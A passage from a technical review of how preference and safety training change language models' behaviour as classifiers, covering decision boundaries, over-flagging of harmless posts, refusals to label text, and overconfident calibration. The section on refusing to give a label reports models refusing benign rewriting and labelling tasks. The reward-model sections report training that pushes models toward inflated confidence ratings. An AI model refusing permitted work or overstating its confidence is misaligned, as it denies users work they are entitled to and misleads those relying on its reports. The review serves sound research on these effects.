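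Plečko and colleagues also checked whether models did worse on questions that mention sex or race, where safety training might make them cautious. Most did slightly worse, but the researchers didn't compare base and tuned versions in this check.

Other work found little loss of performance on broader tests. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) used instruction tuning and preference training to make a model safer in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. The average effect on tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge was minimal. However, the method trained only a small share of the weights, which may have limited any losses, and an average can hide losses on individual tasks.

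*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared safety-trained models with versions that had their safety training removed. It found that the loss of usefulness from safety training differed between languages, so good results in English may not hold for a classifier working in another language. Removing safety training can itself damage other abilities, so the paper suggests that a better test would be to train models from scratch with and without safety training.

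### Drawing a decision boundary

Average accuracy doesn't show which inputs changed label. Mapping a model's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its preferred label changes, can show this. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, 2024) uses pairs of numbers as inputs because ordinary text has no natural pair of axes.

The researchers gave the model examples such as "64 24, Label: Bar" and "96 49, Label: Foo", then asked for the label of a new pair. They generated the examples so that the groups were separated by a straight line or a circle, or formed two interlocking crescents. They then laid a 50 by 50 grid over the plane, asked the model about each of the 2,500 points separately, and coloured each point by the answer. The edges between the colours are the decision boundary.

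The boundaries between labels were jagged even when a straight line would have separated the two groups. Small islands of one label appeared inside regions of the other, so a slight change in the numbers could flip the answer. This happened in models from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters and in GPT-4o. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 256 tended to raise accuracy but didn't smooth the boundary. Shuffling the examples or renaming the labels changed the boundary's shape, and storing the model's weights at lower precision flipped labels where the model was least certain.

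The team repeated the experiment with six text datasets, including ones on sentiment and hate speech, and again found irregular boundaries. However, they first reduced each text to two coordinates and gave the model only those, so the results are weak evidence of how it would label the texts themselves.

None of the comparisons isolates preference training, because the models also differ in size, developer and training data. But one of the models, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model and its boundary was jagged too, so preference training can't be the only cause of jaggedness.

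Zhao and colleagues show that training a model on one classification task can change its decision boundaries on others. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B only on tasks where a straight line separates the classes also smoothed its boundaries on tasks that need a curve and on tasks with three or four labels. However, they trained the model on correct labels, which preference training for conversation rarely includes.

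The same method would work well on matched checkpoints, where a label offset would appear as a shift in the boundary. The number of labels an offset changes depends on how many inputs lie close to the boundary. If the log-odds of "Foo" rise by 0.1 per column from left to right across the grid, an offset of −0.5 would move the boundary five columns and change the labels of 250 points. If they rise by 1 per column, the same offset would move the boundary half a column and change at most 50 labels.

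### Over-flagging in content moderation

A classifier can start to favour one label without losing accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and a model flags 100 posts, 70 of them correctly. It misses 30 hateful posts and wrongly flags 30 others, so its accuracy is 94%. After training, it flags 130 posts, 85 of them correctly. It now misses 15 hateful posts and wrongly flags 45 others. Its accuracy is still 94%, but moderators have 30 more posts to review.

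Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, fell from 70% to 65%. Recall, the share of hateful posts that the model flags, rose from 70% to 85%. When recall is higher than precision, the model flags more posts than there are hateful posts.

*Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found this pattern in LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b on two of three datasets of implicit hate speech. The models often flagged harmless statements that mentioned sensitive groups or topics. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also trained with RLHF but didn't over-flag, so preference training doesn't always produce the pattern. The study didn't test base versions of the models, which might have over-flagged just as much.

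Some errors depend on particular words. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues found that models did poorly both on harmless swearing and on subtle hate without swearing, which suggests that they rely too heavily on profanity. A constant lean towards one label can't explain errors in both directions. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes tests with sentences that combine a slur with praise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful despite the praise, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. These studies don't compare models before and after preference training either.

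*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim) came closer by comparing heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones that have minimal safety training. The safety-trained models labelled hate speech more accurately, at 69.0% against 64.1%. An earlier version (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2025) reported 78.7% for the safety-trained models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even so, the results count against the idea that safety training generally makes models worse at this task. They don't isolate the effect of preference training, because an uncensored model may still have had preference training for helpfulness. A model can also be more accurate overall and still over-flag more, as the example above shows.

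*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) compares base and tuned models more directly. It asked both kinds whether an assistant's message was harmful, and the instruction-tuned models performed strongly and consistently. The researchers optimised the prompts to get the best from each kind of model, which is sensible for choosing a classifier but makes it harder to attribute a difference to tuning.

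### Refusing to give a label

The same study also tested two models trained to correct harmful text. When asked for a yes-or-no label, these models tended to return an improved version of the text instead. Other models refuse some requests that involve hateful text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language, and they refused between 3% and 32% of the requests. Labelling a post is a different task, so models could refuse it less often.

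Refusals can distort results even when every label the model gives is correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and the model refuses to label 32 of the hateful posts but labels all the other posts correctly. A researcher who discards the refusals would estimate that 68 of 968 posts are hateful, or 7% instead of 10%.

InstructGPT provides some before-and-after evidence on non-committal answers, though on factual questions. Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. They published the share of answers that were true and the share that were both true and informative. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". These are the results for the 175B models:

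| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and six worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 34% | 20% |
| Instruction-tuned | 41% | 65% |
| PPO | 50% | 36% |

The PPO model gave more uninformative answers than the base model under both prompts. With the instruction alone, it also gave more than the instruction-tuned model. With worked examples added, it gave far fewer than the instruction-tuned model, so the increase over the base model under that prompt came with instruction tuning.

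## Do the model's scores still match how often it is right?

Since 2022, several teams have compared base models with their tuned versions. The tuned versions' scores were usually worse calibrated, mostly because they were too high.

The training goals suggest a reason. Suppose that label A is right for 70% of one kind of item, and the model cannot tell which ones. In pre-training, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A score of 0.7 for A gives an average penalty of 0.61, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.76, so the model does best by matching the true frequency. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct label, the average reward is 0.58 when the model answers A 70% of the time and 0.70 when it always answers A. This reward pushes the score for A toward 1, and only the KL penalty discourages that.

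Statisticians call a loss "proper" if it is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points out that pre-training and instruction tuning both use a proper loss, while DPO does not. In its test of three versions of Mistral-7B, only the DPO version was badly calibrated.

### The first comparisons

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly studied Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters, and worked examples improved calibration further. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced an option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. Many labelling schemes include a similar category, so a base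 model isn't necessarily a well-calibrated classifier.

In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models' scores looked very badly calibrated, but applying a temperature of 2.5, which divides the log-odds between the options by 2.5 and makes the scores less extreme, largely fixed this on three different sets of questions. Because the same temperature worked on all three, RLHF seems to have mainly sharpened the scores, making them more extreme. The team warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort scores in ways that a temperature can't repair.

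OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training, OpenAI's term for all the tuning that follows pre-training. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The two versions had about the same average accuracy across a range of multiple-choice exams.

These ECE figures may look small because the plots include the model's confidence in all four options. Suppose a model gives its preferred option 0.91 and the other three 0.03 each, and is right 70% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.21 for the preferred option but averages 0.105 over all four. GPT-4's error on its preferred answers could therefore have been well above 0.074.

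*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, using short-answer questions on trivia, science and common misconceptions. The questions had no fixed options, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each and took the share that agreed with the most common one as the model's confidence. The chat version was generally worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.151 on trivia, 0.266 on science and 0.405 on misconceptions.

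Fitting a temperature only reduced the three errors to 0.124, 0.189 and 0.361, so it worked much less well than it did at Anthropic. The sampling method may be partly responsible, because when all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is exactly 1 and no temperature can change it.

### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with two tuned families, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. It used seven tasks, including two ordinary classification tasks, spotting toxic comments and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Averaged over all seven tasks, every tuned model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model.

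To explain this, the researchers separated uncertainty about which answer is right from uncertainty about how to begin the reply:

probability of a label = (probability of that label if the reply opens with a label) × (probability that the reply opens with a label)

In the film review example from the first section, "Negative" had a probability of 0.06, which is its label score (0.60) times the option mass (0.10).

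He et al. used the whole product as the model's confidence. Without worked examples, base models looked underconfident because they seldom began their answers with an option letter. Five examples of the format brought their confidence much closer to their accuracy. Ending the prompt with an opening bracket, so that only the letter was missing, also removed much of the problem.

The tuned models were overconfident with or without examples, and whether or not the prompt supplied the bracket, so tuning had changed both factors. He et al. argue that this happens because training rewards correct answers and preferred formats together. A preferred reply may be both more accurate and better presented than the rejected one, and training does not separate the two.

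They also found that confidence on MMLU rose at every stage of one publicly released training run, but only during DPO in another, although the training data had little to do with exam questions.

### Overconfidence from a much easier task

He and colleagues then tested their explanation by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama base model on a very simple task, picking the option that contained a given word. They ran three versions of the training, each with both supervised training and DPO. The first trained only the format, which for DPO meant preferring "(A)" to "It's (A)", with the same option in both replies. The second trained only the choice of option, and the third trained both.

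Training only the format left accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU close to those of the base model with worked examples, and when done with DPO it also raised accuracy on the simple task from 70.3% to 95.8%. Training the choice, alone or with the format, made the model overconfident on MMLU, and DPO on the choice alone had the worst effect.

This is direct evidence that preference training on one task can distort a model's scores on another. The DPO runs started from the base model, so earlier instruction tuning can't explain the result. The distortion probably arose because the model learned to answer the simple questions perfectly, which justified scores near 1, and then gave similar scores to exam questions it often got wrong.

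However, the experiment used only one small model and trained a small set of added weights. It also trained directly on option letters, which preference data for assistants rarely contains.

### Correcting the scores with the base model

A temperature normally has to be fitted to labelled examples, and a handful of examples gives a poor estimate of accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of items has about a one-in-three chance of getting all of the first five right, which would suggest that its scores should be higher.

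He et al. avoided this by using the base model as the reference. For each task, they chose the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, measured by KL divergence. They arranged five labelled examples in all 120 possible orders. In each order, the first four served as worked examples and the models answered the fifth.

The temperatures for Llama-2-Chat 70B varied widely:

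| Task | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 3.62 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.05 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 2.85 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.27 |
| Film review sentiment | 1.33 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.29 |
| OpenbookQA (common sense) | 1.25 |

The same tuned model can be badly overconfident on one classification task and only slightly overconfident on another. Correction lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.69 on toxic comments, but only to 0.90 on film reviews. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5 would lower it to 0.76 on both, which is too high for toxic comments and too low for film reviews.

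This was the only method tested that improved calibration on all seven tasks. When the researchers applied it separately to the 57 subjects in MMLU, ECE fell in 49 and rose in eight. It fell from 31.3% to 4.8% in professional law but rose from 8.6% to 19.0% in high school biology.

The method needs access to the base model, which must be well calibrated on the task. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) suggests that a different model can serve as the reference. It used Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller base model from another developer, to correct DeepSeek-V3's scores on medical questions, and the corrected ECE was 6.7%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) develops the approach further with models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

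### Why the ranking can survive

Scores that are too high can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives a score of 0.9 to all its correct answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones, its calibration is poor, but a threshold of 0.85 separates them perfectly.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found that the probabilities from 15 chat models were poorly calibrated but still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, though far from perfectly. An earlier version (Plaut et al., 2024) gives results for 14 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, each with two wordings of the prompt. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter in the model's written reply. Most models were clearly overconfident.

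The ranking was measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answer has the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

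More accurate models were generally better at scoring their right answers above their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. Accuracy had no clear relationship with calibration error. Plaut and colleagues therefore expect better models to improve at this ranking without becoming better calibrated, although a sample of 14 could easily miss a modest relationship between accuracy and calibration error.

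Sharpening can raise a model's scores without changing how they rank the items. In a two-label task, it multiplies every item's log-odds by the same factor, so the order stays the same. With more labels, the order can change. Suppose one item's scores over three labels are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another's are 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. Sharpening by a factor of 2.5 raises the first item's top score only to 0.51, because its second-highest score is nearly as large, but raises the second item's to 0.65, which puts the second item ahead.

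The ranking can also be wrong when a user compares items from different tasks. When rescaled with He and colleagues' temperatures, a score of 0.95 on a toxic comment becomes 0.69, while 0.92 on a film review becomes 0.86. Someone who checks labels from both tasks, starting with the lowest raw score, would therefore check the film review first, even though its label is more likely to be right.

Plaut and colleagues didn't test the base versions, so their results don't show whether tuning made the ranking worse. Tian and colleagues have some evidence that it did. They measured Llama-2-70B's accuracy when it answered only the questions on which it was most confident, and averaged this over different cut-offs. The chat version generally did worse than the base version. But this measure also falls if the model simply gets fewer answers right.

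### What happens to a fixed threshold

As in the earlier example of sharpening, a firm that keeps its old threshold will accept labels that it used to send to reviewers. It can avoid this by raising the threshold. If the threshold was 0.9 for a well-calibrated two-label model, and tuning made the model's log-odds 2.5 times as large, the firm would accept the same items as before by raising the threshold to 0.996.

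Even among tuned models, accuracy can differ widely at similar confidence scores. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on US medical exam questions, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when its confidence averaged 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

Finding a new threshold can take few labelled examples. Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions to choose one for each model, and let the model decline to answer when its score fell below that threshold. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and declining earned none. GPT-3.5 Turbo's total rose from 1.7% to 27.0% of the maximum, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0% to 65.2%. Twenty questions worked almost as well as half the dataset, but ten worked much less well.

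A threshold cannot separate answers with identical confidence scores. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A firm that could review the least certain 70% of GPT-4o Mini's answers could not use these scores to decide which of the tied 45.7% to include.

### Confidence stated in words

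Users can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Tian and colleagues found that these stated probabilities were often better calibrated than the ones they estimated from ten samples. One of the best prompts asked for four guesses and a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. This table shows ECE for sampled confidence, followed by ECE for stated confidence:

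| Model | Trivia | Science | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.075 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.432 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 |

The improvement depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for one guess at each science question and then asked in a second message for the probability that the guess was right, ECE was 0.340, worse than with sampling. Reasoning step by step before answering didn't help either.

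Better-calibrated confidence wasn't always more useful for choosing which answers to trust. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling on trivia and science, but was worse at selecting accurate answers. In medicine, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) note in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* that chatbots tend to express high confidence even when wrong.

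Tian and colleagues tested only short factual questions, so it is unclear how far the benefit of asking a model for its confidence extends to classification. Their four-guess prompt doesn't suit a task with two labels. They also compared stated confidence with sampled answers, not with token probabilities, so someone who can read label scores directly may gain less from asking.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

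Overconfidence remains a problem in newer work. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, reports persistent calibration failures, particularly on questions about people.

Models that reason before answering can instead be underconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* describes a case in which the most common answer across samples was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. For example, if a model gives the right label in seven of ten samples on every item, the most common label is always correct, but the estimated confidence is only 0.7. The paper's explanation is that a model can be calibrated only if it can predict its own spread of answers before it starts to write, which is hard when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet.

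Another open question is how much of the miscalibration comes from the chat format. He and colleagues ran their main tests without that format and still found overconfidence, so it can't be the whole explanation, at least for the Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat models they tested. When they wrapped the questions as a conversation and included worked examples, accuracy and ECE stayed about the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) investigates the effect of the chat format, but incorrectly states that all earlier work had tested tuned models only in that format.

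The before-and-after comparisons from 2025 and 2026 described here used models with openly released weights. For closed models, the label scores are sometimes unavailable. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had to estimate confidence from samples because many closed models didn't return token probabilities. Plaut and colleagues later obtained them for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but Proboszcz and Cichosz reported in 2026 that OpenAI had stopped offering them after the GPT-4.1 series. Users of later models can still estimate confidence by sampling repeatedly, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one and give confidence only in steps of 0.1.

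## Is preference training the cause, or the instruction tuning before it?

Suppose a base model has an ECE of 0.05 and its chat version 0.13. If the checkpoint saved between instruction tuning and preference training has an ECE of 0.12, instruction tuning caused nearly all of the increase. If that checkpoint has an ECE of 0.06, preference training caused nearly all of it. Comparing only the base and chat models can't distinguish these cases, so finding which stage was responsible requires checkpoints of the same model from just before and just after preference training.

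The stage-by-stage results mentioned so far don't agree. He and colleagues followed two public training runs. Confidence on MMLU rose at every stage of one run but only during DPO in the other. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found poor calibration only in the DPO version of Mistral-7B.

Four other studies compare models before and after preference training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found almost no change in calibration. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) found that calibration got slightly worse when RLHF followed instruction tuning. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that models state higher confidence afterwards. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence, although expected calibration error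 (ECE) fell in its own experiment.

| Study | Starting model | Training compared | Source of the reward | Confidence measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B after instruction tuning | PPO | GPT-4's rankings | Token probabilities |
| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA-7B with and without instruction tuning | PPO, SuperHF | Human comparisons | Probabilities of answer letters |
| Leng and colleagues | Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B after instruction tuning | PPO, DPO | Preference data | A rating from 0 to 10 written by the model |
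| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning | Supervised tuning, GRPO, DPO | Correct answers | Label scores, or the score for "yes" when asked if its answer is correct |

The studies control for different things. Zhu's team and Leng's team mainly compare a model before and after one more training stage, so some of the change could come from further training of any kind. Mukobi's team used the same reward model with two training methods. Xie's team gave three methods the same examples and the same number of steps, which isolates the effect of the training goal, but their starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning.

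### Little change after instruction tuning

Zhu and colleagues instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs (passes through the data) on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. They then ran PPO for three epochs. They trained the reward model on GPT-4's rankings of answers from three models, including GPT-4 itself, rather than on human preferences.

The team measured ECE on three tasks: predicting a token in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions after five worked examples. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and in almost every set-up more epochs made it worse still. PPO then caused "no significant degeneration in ECE", even with more epochs. The team plotted the ECE values as bars and described no statistical test, so this finding is their judgement that the values barely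 changed.

The training method may explain part of this result. The team ran PPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In instruction tuning, extra epochs with LoRA often changed ECE by only about 0.001, while training all the weights visibly worsened calibration. PPO on all the weights might also have done more harm. The paper doesn't report how much the reward rose or how much PPO changed the model, so the change may have been small.

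Instruction tuning could also have already pushed most scores so high that further sharpening would barely affect ECE. For example, sharpening by 2.5 raises a score of 0.98 by only 0.02.

### A small loss with PPO

Mukobi and colleagues also started from LLaMA-7B and compared PPO with their own method, SuperHF. Like Lin and colleagues' main method, SuperHF trains the model on the reply that the reward model scores highest, in this case out of 16. It also adds a KL penalty.

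They measured calibration on MMLU from the probabilities of the four answer letters. They sorted these probabilities into ten bins, found the share of correct options in each bin and calculated the mean squared gap from perfect calibration. These figures aren't comparable with ECE.

| Starting model | Before | After PPO | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
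| Instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

Square roots give a typical gap of 9.0 percentage points for the instruction-tuned model, 10.1 after PPO and 7.1 after SuperHF. The team ran 20 random seeds to check the reward but reported only one calibration figure per model, so a one-point change could be due to chance.

PPO appears to have improved the base model's calibration, but it didn't significantly raise the reward, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of successful preference training. When PPO started from the instruction-tuned model, it did raise the reward, and calibration became slightly worse.

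Instruction tuning improved calibration here, but Zhu's team generally found the opposite with the same base model. The instruction data may explain the difference. Mukobi's team used 12,379 examples from a different dataset, and Zhu's team found that the choice of data mattered. When Zhu's team trained on conversations written by volunteers, calibration on MMLU was better than the base model's after one epoch, then quickly deteriorated.

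Mukobi's team suggest that SuperHF improves calibration because it uses an ordinary supervised loss. The loss can't be the whole explanation, because SuperHF trains the model on whichever replies the reward model selects. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the reward model always scores A higher. Almost every set of 16 samples contains at least one A, so the selected reply is nearly always A. Minimizing the supervised loss then pushes the model towards always answering A, even if A is right only 60% of the time. The KL penalty limits this effect and may have protected calibration.

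### Higher stated confidence

Leng and colleagues asked models to answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Before preference training, the models used a range of ratings. After PPO or DPO, most ratings were near the top of the scale.

The effect on calibration was less consistent. This table gives results before and after PPO on four sets of multiple-choice questions, when the model answered without explaining its reasoning.

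| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Science | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 |
| Llama3-8B | Common sense | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 |
| Llama3-8B | Misconceptions | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 |
| Llama3-8B | Professional exams | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0.431 → 0.408 |
| Mistral-7B | Science | 88.2% → 89.0% | 0.095 → 0.097 |
| Mistral-7B | Common sense | 77.4% → 77.5% | 0.163 → 0.177 |
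| Mistral-7B | Misconceptions | 57.0% → 58.3% | 0.331 → 0.334 |
| Mistral-7B | Professional exams | 50.3% → 49.9% | 0.413 → 0.430 |

With PPO, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 13 of 24 comparisons across both models, all six datasets and two kinds of prompt, although Leng's team describe PPO as making calibration worse. With DPO, ECE fell in 16 of 24.

An overconfident model's confidence can rise while its ECE falls if its accuracy rises more. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, PPO raised average confidence in all 24 comparisons, by at most 2.3 percentage points. Llama3-8B's accuracy usually rose more than its confidence, so the gap between them narrowed. Mistral-7B's accuracy hardly changed on most of the multiple-choice questions, so its gap widened slightly.

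Some of the gain in accuracy may come from sharpening, because the researchers sampled answers according to the model's probabilities. Sharpening makes the sampled answer more likely to be the model's preferred label, which raises accuracy when that label is usually right.

### Reward models that favour high ratings

To find out why confidence rose, Leng and colleagues took pairs of better and worse answers from a public test of reward models and added random confidence ratings. When the same answer appeared once with a high rating and once with a low one, the reward model they used to train Llama3-8B gave the high rating a higher score 97% of the time for better answers and 94% of the time for worse ones. Without ratings, it scored the better answer higher in 83% of pairs, but that fell to 48% when the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer a high one. Every reward model they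 tested had some bias toward high ratings, though it was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a rating.

This bias can't act directly in ordinary PPO if the training prompts never ask for a confidence rating. The team therefore ran another version with the same reward model, in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one. Llama3-8B's ECE on the professional exam questions was 0.431 before PPO, 0.408 after the ordinary version, and 0.495 after the version with rating requests. In that last case, the model's average stated confidence was close to 100%. The effect on Mistral-7B was smaller and less consistent. For Llama3-8B at least, the biased reward harmed calibration much more when training included the kind of output that the researchers later measured.

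### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. PPO-M gives the reward model extra training on answers with random ratings. It teaches the reward model to score a better answer higher when its rating is high, and a worse answer higher when its rating is low. The loss for each pair of answers is

−log σ(better answer rated high − better answer rated low) − log σ(worse answer rated low − worse answer rated high)

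where each phrase stands for a reward and σ(d) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)).

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the rating from the answer, scores the answer and compares this reward with a running average:

new reward = reward + 2 × (reward − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Stated confidence ranges from 0 to 1. If the average reward is 1.0 and an answer's reward is 1.5, a confidence of 0.9 raises that reward to 1.9, and a confidence of 0.1 lowers it to 1.1. If the answer's reward is 0.5, a confidence of 0.9 lowers it to 0.1, and a confidence of 0.1 raises it to 0.9.

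PPO-M lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-C lowered it in all 24. On common-sense questions, Llama3-8B's ECE was 0.173 with ordinary PPO, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. The team also adapted PPO-M's loss to DPO. On the same questions, Mistral-7B's ECE was 0.177 after ordinary DPO, 0.116 after further training with ordinary DPO on the new data, and 0.051 with the adapted loss.

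ECE can fall without the ratings getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M's ratings separated them better than ordinary PPO's in only 13 of 24 comparisons. On the misconceptions questions, the model trained with ordinary PPO favoured a rating of 10, and the PPO-M model favoured 9. Changing every 10 to a 9 lowers ECE by 0.1 if the model is overconfident, but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

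The PPO-C formula doesn't reward accurate ratings either. Because the adjustment is proportional to confidence, a model does best by stating 10 whenever it expects an above-average reward and 0 whenever it expects a below-average one. The improvement in calibration therefore depends on training stopping before the model learns to give these extreme ratings. Raising the weight in the formula from 0.5 to 2 lowered Llama3-8B's ECE on common-sense questions from 0.155 to 0.046, but it also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, which measures response quality, from 8.03 to 7.87.

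Both remedies target the ratings a model writes. The researchers didn't test whether they also improve label scores.

### Does the training goal explain overconfidence?

In an argument much like the one in the previous section, Xie and colleagues say that the training goal of supervised tuning favours calibrated scores, while the goals of reinforcement learning and DPO favour extreme ones.

The argument about supervised tuning applies to tasks that the training data covers. Training on thousands of labelled news articles should calibrate a model's scores for news topics, but training on recipes and emails may not. Repeated training on a small dataset can also make a model assign very high probabilities to answers it has memorised, and it may then do the same on new examples. This would fit the finding by Zhu's team that longer instruction tuning usually harmed calibration more.

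Xie's team argue that reinforcement learning makes even a slight advantage grow until the favoured answer is almost certain. Their formula leaves out the KL penalty, which limits this growth. Suppose a calibrated model gives label A a score of 0.70 in a two-label task, and each correct label earns a reward of 1. Answering A earns 0.4 more on average than answering B, so at the optimum described earlier, the log-odds of A rise by 0.4 ÷ β. A's score rises to only 0.78 when β is 1, but to 0.99 when β is 0.1. Xie's team set β to 0.001 for GRPO, which would raise the log-odds by 400. Their conclusion holds at that setting if training gets anywhere near the optimum, but it doesn't hold for every β.

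The case against DPO is stronger. Suppose that each training pair prefers the correct label to the other one. For items like the one above, A wins 70% of the pairs, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. The DPO loss is lowest when β times the *change* in the model's log-odds equals 0.85. A calibrated model already had log-odds of 0.85 before training, so the result is

new log-odds = old log-odds × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

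This only sharpens the scores. Even with β at 1, the log-odds double and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.84. At the team's setting of 0.05, the log-odds are multiplied by 21. The calculation assumes that the training pairs compare labels, so it doesn't show what happens to label scores when the pairs compare essays or advice.

### Testing the argument on Qwen3-4B

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 35,000 examples from the same seven benchmarks they used for testing. Four of the benchmarks were classification tasks, including AG News, where the model sorts news articles into four topics. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For classification, DPO paired the correct label with a randomly chosen wrong one.

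In this table, "ranking" is how often a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one.

| Version | Average ECE | Average ranking | AG News accuracy | AG News ECE | AG News ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.163 | 80.6% | 85.6% | 0.132 | 75.0% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.034 | 87.9% | 90.4% | 0.022 | 84.2% |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 80.9% | 88.8% | 0.108 | 70.0% |
| DPO | 0.117 | 78.5% | 89.5% | 0.101 | 75.1% |

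Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell with both GRPO and DPO, meaning calibration improved, although the paper's abstract reports that both methods made confidence less reliable. The average ranking score hardly changed with GRPO and fell by about two points with DPO, but GRPO lowered it by five points on AG News.

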